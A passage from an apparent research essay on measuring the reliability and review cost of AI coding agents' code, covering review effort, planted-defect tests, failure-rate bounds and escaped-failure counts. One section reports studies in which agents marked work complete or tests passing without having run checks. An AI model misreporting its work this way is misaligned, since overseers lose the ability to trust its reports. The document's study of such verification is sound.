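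| Share of the agent's code that people rewrite or discard | Faulty code that they keep |

Time to merge is a poor substitute for any of these because it includes waiting. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used the features of newly submitted changes to predict both comments and time to merge, and predicted time to merge less well. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) therefore counts comments and reviews instead. It found that agents' changes tend either to merge immediately or to go through repeated revisions and fail.

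Comparisons of review effort can also depend on whether a study measures rounds, comments or time to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes went through no more rounds than others but drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' changes drew slightly more comments than people's but merged slightly faster.

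Reviewers also use comments to give agents instructions, which they rarely do when a person wrote the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 25.9% of human comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. Such a comment may start a round of rework that a human author would have done without being asked.

### How much of an agent's code people keep

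In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The researchers replayed every edit in sequence to identify which lines in a commit came from the agent. They then divided the number of agent-written lines that reached a commit by the total number the agent had written, including lines it later replaced itself.

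In the data's first release, in April 2026, 44.3% of the agents' code survived into commits. *Beyond Code Generation* and others cite the April figure, but the September release, with almost 18,000 sessions, gives 59.4%. Most of the loss came from people deleting the agent's code before committing. Between the releases, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved by 15 points in five months.

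A higher survival rate can also mean that users checked less. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automated scanner found about three times as many new security problems per line in the first group. The tasks may have differed, so this is only weak evidence that users checked less. The data also leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, which inflates the survival rate.

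Much of the human effort came before a change was ready for review. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and answered its work with a correction, rejection or failure report in another 45.7%. A language model classified these answers, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking its labels at face value. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. A company that starts measuring review effort when a change is submitted would miss all of this work.

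### Clear work or careless approval

A short review can mean that the change was easy to check or that the reviewer barely looked. A study by He and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell which. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes up to April 2026 at a company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year.

| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
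| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month, although AI tools may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted the tools with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 46%.

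The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. If reviewers were approving more faulty code, reverts should have risen faster than changes. Instead, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while changes per developer rose 1.8-fold.

He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower decline. Fast growth in the number of changes makes the revert rate look lower, because reverts of older changes are divided by a larger number of new ones. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, and the data don't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

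A more direct test is to plant known defects in some changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The test also needs sound changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to test an AI reviewer of scientific code. Automated checks missed 47 of the defects. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of those 47 and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most sound changes.

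A comment about a fault should not count as a catch unless it stops the change. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI reviewers examined patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the reviewer named a specific concern about how the code worked and passed the patch anyway.

Planted-fault tests give imprecise results when they use few faults. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, and someone has to make sure that none of them reaches users. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision. Knowing about the test may therefore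 improve reviews, but the result is then a poor guide to how people reviewed before.

A second review can estimate the share of real faults that reviewers catch. Another engineer reviews a random sample of the original submissions without seeing the first review. Suppose the first reviewer found 30 faults and the second found 24, of which 20 were the same. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second's 24, or 83%. If that rate applies to all faults, there were 30 ÷ 0.83, or about 36. The two reviewers found 34 different faults between them, so both missed about two. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, this method overestimates the catch rate and underestimates the number missed.

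Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. This would expose someone who approved code without reading it, but a person can understand a change and still miss a fault in it.

Tests like these could also help settle whether silent approvals are worth keeping. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile and creates only "the appearance of assurance". If a company's reviewers missed most planted faults, it would have evidence for the second claim. Giving reviewers an AI-written review may not help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

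### How much less checking a better agent justifies

Reviewers should spend less time on an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how much less. Suppose a share q of changes contain a fault, and a reviewer who keeps looking takes κ minutes on average to find one. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A fault costs d minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. The review time that minimises the total is

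V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − d)

If q is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. With κ = 5, d = 10 and c = 600, q₀ is about 0.85%. A fault rate of 10% then justifies about 12 minutes of review per change, and a rate of 1% justifies less than a minute. Cutting the fault rate to a tenth reduces the justified review time by about 11.5 minutes, but halving it does so by only 3.5 minutes. A team that has shortened its reviews by 12 minutes should therefore have evidence that its agent's fault rate has fallen to about a tenth of what it was.

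Suppose instead that the agent still has faults in 10% of its changes, but the reviewers believe the rate is 1%. They save about 12 minutes per change, and the share of changes with an escaped fault rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. When the time lost to those faults is included, the company loses 33.5 minutes per change.

Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used one model and no people. The exact formula also depends on how quickly reviewers find faults, but Lijo shows that overtrust never improves quality, whatever that speed is assumed to be.

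### When an agent saves human time

Suppose a person takes B minutes to write a change and a colleague takes R minutes to review it. If an agent writes the change instead, someone spends r minutes reviewing it. With probability p it merges. Otherwise a person has to do the task after all, which takes another B + R. The expected human time with the agent is

r + (1 − p)(B + R)

This is less than B + R when

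r < p(B + R)

At the invented company, reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of the agent's changes and merge 75% of them. The agent saves time only if 30 < 0.75(B + R), where B is the time a person would take to write the change and R is the time to review that person's work. B + R must therefore be more than 40 minutes. If R is also 30 minutes, the agent saves time on any change that would take a person more than 10 minutes to write.

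The 280 tasks that never reached review don't affect this threshold if nobody spends time on the agent's attempts, because a person would have done those tasks anyway. But someone usually has to describe each task to the agent. If that takes five minutes for each of the 1,000 tasks, the threshold rises to about 49 minutes.

The value of p has to come from real reviews because a benchmark score would usually be too high. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The rule is too harsh when a rejected change was a duplicate, because nobody has to redo the work.

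Escaped failures raise the threshold further. If a share f of the agent's merged changes fail, compared with f₀ of people's, and each failure takes c minutes to deal with, the rule becomes

r < p[B + R − (f − f₀)c]

In the invented example, 5% of the agent's merged changes fail, and each failure takes ten hours to repair. If the odds of failure are 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for repairs, about 3.1% of people's changes fail. The agent's extra failures add about 11 minutes of repair per merged change, so a task must now take people more than 51 minutes for the agent to save time.

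When the cost of a failure is unknown, it is more useful to calculate how high it would have to be to cancel the savings. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost, and divides the time saved per task by the number of extra faults per task. For the invented company, the results per reviewed change are:

| Human time per task without the agent (B + R) | Time saved before counting failures | Break-even cost of one failure |
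|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 18 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 82.5 minutes | 99 hours |

The agent is a poor choice for 45-minute tasks, because a failure takes ten hours of human time, more than twice the break-even amount. For 2.5-hour tasks, it would still save time if failures took several times as long.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses a similar rule. It adds the model's running time, an expert's review time, and the time a human takes to do the task multiplied by the chance that the model's work isn't good enough. Lijo points out that OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, while by this calculation work with GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Even if every answer had been right, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

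The rule adds up everyone's time, but the person who decides to use the agent may spend only part of it. A developer who gives the agent a task saves the time of writing the code, while a colleague does the review and the operations team handles any incident. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict and shows that delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution.

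### METR's productivity trials

Randomised trials can measure total human time directly, including the time people spend writing prompts and correcting the agent. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

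The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it was less precise than the headline figure suggested. Lijo's reanalysis found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages over tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant also describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

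Developers holding back tasks became a much bigger problem in METR's February follow-up (METR, 2026). The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

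METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people further. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

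METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, published in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. This may be partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. For such a task, the break-even rule overstates the saving, because nobody would have spent B + R on it. Self-reports can also be very inaccurate. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

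In July, METR (2026) instead estimated the productivity gain from output, starting from an eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic. The model splits work into coding and everything else, and assumes people divide their time between the two optimally. In its simplest version, the overall gain is 8^β, where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If that share was one-third, people became twice as productive. This method avoids selection and faulty memory, but it assumes that the extra code is worth as much per line as the old code.

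### The ratio of checking cost to generation cost

*Beyond Code Generation* proposes a ratio that Bhati calls the "Verification Tax":

(automated checks + review + security analysis + rework) ÷ cost of generating the changes

The invented company spends $1,800 on checks, $36,000 on review and $10,000 on the model. Its ratio of check, review and rework costs to model costs is 3.8, or 6.5 if it counts the $27,000 for repairs and incidents as rework. The formula has no term for incidents, so two companies with the same costs could report different ratios.

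A high ratio may mean that the agent's work is weak or the checks are inefficient, but it may also mean that the tasks are risky and deserve careful checking. The ratio also rises when generation gets cheaper. If the price of the model halved, the company's ratio would rise from 3.8 to 7.6, even though the company would be spending less and checking just as well.

A ratio of zero would mean not checking at all. If the invented company dropped human review, its ratio would fall from 3.8 to 0.18 and it would save $36,000. But it would also merge the 180 changes that its reviewers rejected. At $1,000 per failure, 36 extra failures would cancel the saving.

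Bhati recommends reducing the cost of checking only if reliability stays the same, or improving reliability at the same cost. If the invented company cut each review from 30 minutes to 20, it would save 120 hours in total, but the change would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than 12 extra failures.

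## Residual uncertainty after all checks pass

A change can still be wrong after it has passed every test and a reviewer has approved it. We don't know the chance that an accepted change is wrong, or how accurate any estimate of that chance is. In the invented example, 27 of the company's 540 merged changes failed within 30 days, or 5%. A team with one failure in 20 merged changes would also report 5%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 24%, compared with about 3.5% to 7.2% for the company.

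Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability, so their confidence in it needs formal treatment too. Suppose a manager is 95% sure that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. If the manager is wrong, the rate could be anything up to 100%. In that worst case, the overall chance that the next change fails would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that doubt about an estimate can add more to the chance of failure than the estimated failure rate does.

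### Updating after each check

Suppose 20% of an agent's proposed changes are wrong, the tests catch 80% of those, and neither the tests nor the reviewer ever rejects a correct change. For 1,000 changes, the numbers are:

| Stage | Wrong changes left | Correct changes left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the tests | 40 | 800 | 4.8% |
| After a reviewer who catches 60% of the remaining wrong changes | 16 | 800 | 2.0% |
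| After a reviewer who catches only 10% of them | 36 | 800 | 4.3% |

The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of wrong changes per correct one. If a check catches a share c of wrong changes and rejects a share b of correct ones, then

odds after = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − b)

The odds that a change is wrong start at 0.25. The tests multiply them by 0.2 and the better reviewer by 0.4, which leaves odds of 0.02, so 2.0% of the changes that pass both checks are wrong. This share rises slightly if a check also rejects correct changes. If the tests rejected 10% of correct changes, 5.3% of the changes left after the tests alone would be wrong, instead of 4.8%.

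The result also depends on how good the agent's work is before any checks. If 40% of the proposed changes were wrong, the same tests and the better reviewer would leave 5.1% wrong. A company that switches to a weaker agent will therefore merge more faults, even though every merged change has passed the same checks as before.

### Checks that miss the same faults

The 60% and 10% in the table are the reviewers' catch rates for faults that the tests missed. A reviewer's catch rate for all faults can be very different. For example, a reviewer who sees all 200 wrong changes might catch 120 of them, or 60%. If the tests catch 160 of the 200, including 116 of the reviewer's 120, then the reviewer catches only 4 of the 40 that the tests missed, or 10%.

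*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that the others can still work if one fails. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that the teams made similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input that another version has failed on.

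The size of this effect depends on how much the difficulty varies. If m is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault, the chance that two equally good reviewers both miss a randomly chosen fault is

(average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults on average, and neither sees the other's comments. If all faults are equally hard to find, 16% of them get past both reviewers. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any fault in one half and a 70% chance of missing any fault in the other, 25% get past both, even though each reviewer still misses 40% on average.

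AI reviewers may make the same mistakes, and not only because they find the same things difficult. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong probability that all of them would fail. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a request and writes its own tests may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

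A company that uses planted faults to measure a later check should count only the faults that the earlier checks miss, as in the test of the AI reviewer for astrophysics code.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an agent's changes fail independently with probability p. The chance that n changes in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, we need enough trials that an agent with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

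n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. After n trials without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Estimated chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 152 | 2.0% | 0.65% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.033% |
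| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.0033% |

The right-hand column is a best guess, 1/(n + 2), which follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely before the trials. The middle column is a cautious limit, so a company should say which of the two it is reporting.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one failure is allowed. To pass reliably, an agent must have a true failure rate well below that limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true rate must be at most about 0.017%.

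The invented company merges 135 changes a week. It would need a little over two weeks to merge 299 changes and 22 weeks to merge 2,995, plus 30 days to see whether the last ones fail. These calculations also assume that the trials resemble future work and that someone would notice every failure. If the company's monitoring detects only half of all failures, 299 apparently clean changes put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2%, not 1%. If nobody knows what share it detects, the clean changes don't set any limit.

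### 152 successes in 152 runs

What counts as a failure matters just as much. Calboreanu (2026), in *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration*, describes a system that reads planning documents, keeps a backlog of about 1,600 items in step with the issue tracker Jira, and sends some of them to an AI model to fix. All 152 runs in the initial evaluation succeeded, and Calboreanu reports a 95% confidence interval of 97.6% to 100%. (The lower end is slightly more cautious than the table's 2.0% because the interval is two-sided.)

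The arithmetic is right, but "success" meant only that a run did not end in a state the system couldn't recover from. A run could meet that standard without fixing anything, or after making a wrong fix. The 152 runs affected only 30 Jira issues. The interval is evidence that the scheduling, locking and recovery code works, but it doesn't estimate how often the system writes correct code.

A small part of the study, covering ten security tickets, comes closer to that question. The system handled six from start to finish by its own classification, although a person edited the code for two of those. People completed two more, and the last two closed because of a policy decision. The system therefore completed four of the ten without a person editing code, a success rate of 40% with an interval of roughly 17% to 69%.

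The 152 runs were also not independent trials. They used the same scripts on the same codebase, and a fault that appears only when Jira is down could have gone undetected in all of them. Calboreanu acknowledges that the protocol for Jira outages has not been tested in a real outage.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini studied a harder version of this problem, in systems whose failure could kill people. Civil aircraft had a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge could conclude from a program that had run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

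t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, after 1,000 of an agent's changes have been merged without a failure, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will fail.

Prior knowledge can help only if it is very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, with only 1,000 hours available for testing. The assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before testing begins. A good record with a development method doesn't justify such a belief. If all n past projects succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects.

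Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

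These results are sometimes cited as proof that testing can't support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any such limit. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made long tests much cheaper by then, but that shifted the doubt to whether the test environment was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was correct. Running a coding agent on millions of automatically graded tasks creates the same problem, because the sampling error becomes tiny and grader errors account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

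### Estimating faults that nobody has seen

A record of past failures also contains information about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked out how to use it for animal species, and credited the central formula to Alan Turing. If a sample of N animals contains n₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

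n₁ / N

We can see why by treating one animal in the sample as the last one caught. Its species would have been new at that point only if no other animal in the sample belonged to it, which is true of n₁ of the N animals.

Suppose the invented company sorts its 27 failures by cause and finds that nine causes occurred only once. About a third of its future failures will then have causes it has never seen, so adding a check for each known cause would still miss many failures. The estimate is rough with so few failures, and depends on how finely the company divides the causes.

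The formula is less helpful when there have been no failures, because it then gives an estimate of zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem for fuzzing, which tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The "species" are the paths that inputs take through the program. If no input has exposed an error, any input that would expose one must take a path the test hasn't reached. The chance of reaching a new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance of exposing an error.

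If 50 of the paths found by a million inputs appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 0.005%, so a new path should turn up after about 20,000 more inputs. For inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the rule for failure-free trials gives a tighter limit on the error rate, 0.0003%, but the path count also shows whether testing is still reaching new behaviour.

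Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But many fuzzers favour inputs that have recently reached new parts of the program, which changes the odds during the test. In one run, the share of the program's statements that the fuzzer had reached was forecast to rise by about one percentage point between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose by about 13.

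An upper limit on the failure rate estimated from fuzzing applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors its detector can recognise. Regehr ran about 200,000 tests with each tool on the repaired C compiler and found no errors. This puts the compiler's failure rate at no more than about 0.0015%, but only for the kinds of program each tool generates.

### Counting escaped failures

Testing before the merge can only estimate how many faults will escape. A company has to follow its changes after the merge to find out how many did, and there are several ways to count those faults.

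| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone later removes ÷ merged changes | Faults that people fix with a new change |
| Repair rate | Merged changes that need a later fix ÷ merged changes | Fixes that nobody links to the original change |
| Change failure rate | Releases that need a rollback or urgent fix ÷ releases | Faults that nobody treats as urgent |
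| Incident rate | Incidents ÷ changes, or incidents ÷ months | Faults too small for anyone to declare an incident |

Change failure rate is the most widely used of these, and it depends heavily on release size. Suppose the invented company releases a batch of 27 changes on each of the 20 working days. If 5% of the changes fail at random, the chance that a release contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. If the company released every change separately, its change failure rate would be 5%, even though the software and its faults would be identical.

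Incident counts also need a denominator. Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports that lack a denominator only to study causes, not to calculate rates. The denominator might be changes, hours of agent work or tool calls. The choice affects the trend, because an agent that doubles a company's output could double the incidents per month while the incidents per change stay the same.

Some faults take a long time to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. One company running one copy would probably never notice such a fault. If 5,000 customers each ran a copy continuously, it would cause about one error a year. Software can therefore look good in a 30-day count at one company and still cause trouble when many people use it.

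The count should also group failures by the month the change merged and cover the same number of days after merging for every change. Otherwise a fast-growing team looks better than it is, as happened with the revert rate at He and colleagues' company.

After a failed release at the invented company, someone has to work out which of 27 changes was responsible. The engineers may revert all of them to restore service quickly, which adds 26 sound changes to the revert count. Some failures occur only when two otherwise harmless changes are combined, and an agent's change can also expose an old fault in code that a person wrote. If the company had 36 failures but could trace only 27, its reported rate would be 5%, while the true rate could be as high as 6.7%. It should therefore also publish the number of untraced failures.

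None of these rates accounts for severity. A misspelled label and a lost database can each count as one failure, so the records need severity classes that the company defines before it sees the results.

### DORA's findings on AI and stability

The best-known measurements of this kind come from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams about throughput and stability, which includes how often releases fail. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. The throughput result reversed in 2025. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the new finding as higher throughput with AI, but often lower stability.

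These are associations in survey data. Teams under pressure to deliver faster may both adopt more AI and release more faults, in which case AI would not be the cause. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) offers the explanation that AI strengthens whatever a team already does, including its bad practices. If so, an average over all teams is a poor guide to what will happen in any one team.

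DORA followed this with a report on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) dates the report to May 2026 and says it describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months before output climbs. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. These rates come from a financial model rather than a count of failures, but they illustrate how a small increase in the failure rate can hide a larger increase in total failures. If a company also made 50% more releases, it would have 80% more failed ones.

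The same article reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have produced fewer than half as many pull requests as before. The figures probably come from different samples, so combining them would be a mistake.

More recent data on automated builds look better, though they exclude escaped failures, which automated checks miss by definition. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers more than 22 million automated workflows that ran in August 2026 on CircleCI, a commercial service for building and testing code. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing those branches sooner when they broke.

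### The agent's own report as evidence

An agent usually ends its work with a message saying that the task is complete and the tests pass. We can treat that message as another check and ask how often it would appear on a wrong change. Suppose the agent sends it for 95% of its correct changes and 80% of its wrong ones. The message then multiplies the odds that a change is wrong by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. If 20% of all changes are wrong, 17.4% of those with a success message are wrong. Test results from the company's own system would lower the figure much further, to 4.8% in the earlier example.

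In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined whether agents had checked their work before reporting it complete. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot's agent mode in a code editor between April and October 2026. The agent kept a to-do list and marked 322 items complete after editing files for them. For 136 of these items (42.2%), it had run some kind of check between the last edit and marking the item complete.

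A check in this study could be a test, a build, a run of the changed program or a look at a web page. Khan and Kumar K S recorded only whether a check ran, not whether it passed, so 42.2% is probably too high as a measure of justified claims. But an agent may reasonably finish several items and then test them together. They also looked at whole episodes, each running from one developer message to the next, and estimated that 23.4% of episodes with code edits ended without any check after the last edit (interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

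The study's method had to recognise checks from the agent's logs, and the first version missed many. It classified 42.1% of the episodes as unchecked, compared with 25.1% for the final version, before a correction for remaining errors. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of the changed code. The developer may also have tested some of the work by hand, which the logs would not show. The study shows that unsupported claims of completion occur in real work, but it covers one person and one product, so it can't establish how common they are elsewhere.

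*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent-written changes meant to make software faster or more efficient with 1,130 written by people. Of the agents' changes, 82.3% came with some evidence of validation, but only 50.9% of those included a performance measurement. That is about 42% of all the agents' changes, and the figure for people was almost the same. Agents were less likely to cite benchmarks and more likely to argue from the code, although the difference in benchmark use had disappeared by the end of the study period in June 2026.

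Agents' stated confidence is a weak substitute for evidence because it is often poorly calibrated. A report is more useful to a company if it includes the command the agent ran, its output and the version of the code it ran on, because another program can then repeat the command and compare the results. The version matters because any later edit can make the result out of date.

### When old evidence stops applying

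A new model can make a whole record of results out of date. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about a system expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that engineers should retest whatever the change may have affected. In the Jira study, for example, Calboreanu replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude after the initial deployment and consolidated 11 scheduled components into seven. The 152 successful runs are therefore weaker evidence about the new system than about the old one.

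Even repairing a fault weakens the evidence from a program's past record because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the fix can introduce another fault, possibly a worse one. To be confident that the program is at least as reliable as before, someone has to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Adding a line to an agent's instructions could likewise correct one bad behavior and introduce another.

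Evidence from an old model may still count toward a new one, but there is no standard rule for how much. Suppose a company has 2,995 changes without a failure under its old model, enough to put the failure rate below 0.1%. If it counts each as a tenth of a change under the new model, it has the equivalent of 299, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1%. The one-tenth is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are, and the same difficulty applies to two versions of an agent.

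A company also needs to measure again how many faults its checks catch whenever it changes models, because a reviewer may catch 60% of one model's faults and far fewer of the next model's. The Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge wrongly accepted much more work from newer models.

The evidence can weaken even if the agent and its checks stay exactly the same. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, studied self-driving cars that move to a new city, where they meet a different mix of driving situations. They estimate the chance of failure as

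Σ pᵢ / (tᵢ + 2)

Here pᵢ is the share of use in category i, and tᵢ is the number of tests in that category, all of which passed. Suppose a coding agent has completed 990 small fixes and 10 database migrations without a failure. If migrations are 1% of its future work, its estimated failure rate is 0.18%. If migrations are 30%, the estimate is 2.6%, about 14 times as high, because more of the work falls in a category with only ten tests.

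### Averages and rare severe harm

An average failure rate can be accurate and still leave out most of the risk. In the invented example, 5% of merged changes fail and each failure takes ten hours to repair, which averages half an hour per change. If one change in 10,000 also destroys customers' data, and recovery takes 20,000 hours of work, that adds an average of two hours per change, four times as much as all the ordinary failures.

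The company would probably see no sign of this in its records, because the chance of at least one such disaster among 540 changes is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the company would need 29,956 changes without a disaster. At 135 changes a week, that would take more than four years, and the company would have replaced its agent many times by then.

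Haensel and colleagues use a method that can shorten the wait. They break risk into three parts for each dangerous situation: how often it arises, how likely the system is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure does. The overall risk is the sum of the products:

risk = Σ (frequency × chance of failure × severity)

For a car, one such situation is a burst tyre, which engineers can simulate thousands of times instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. For a coding agent, it could be a database migration. If migrations are 1% of the agent's changes and only they can destroy data, the company can have the agent carry out 299 varied migrations on copies of its databases. If none of them destroys data, the limit is 1% of migrations, or 0.01% of all changes. Reaching the same limit with ordinary changes would take 29,956 of them without data loss. This assumes that the copies behave like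 the real databases and that the company is right that only migrations can destroy data.

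## Risk-bounded throughput

A company that wants to merge some of its agent's changes without human review has to decide which ones. Risk-bounded throughput is the number of changes per week it can accept this way while their failure rate stays under a set limit. If g is a rule for accepting changes, T is the number of weeks and r is the limit, the measure is

the largest N(g) / T for which U(g) ≤ r

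N(g) is the number of changes the rule accepts in that time. U(g) is an upper confidence bound, usually at 95%, on the share of accepted changes that fail. A production-qualified change only has to pass its gates, while this measure also limits how often changes that pass can fail later. A company that can estimate the harm from each failure could instead limit the expected harm per accepted change.

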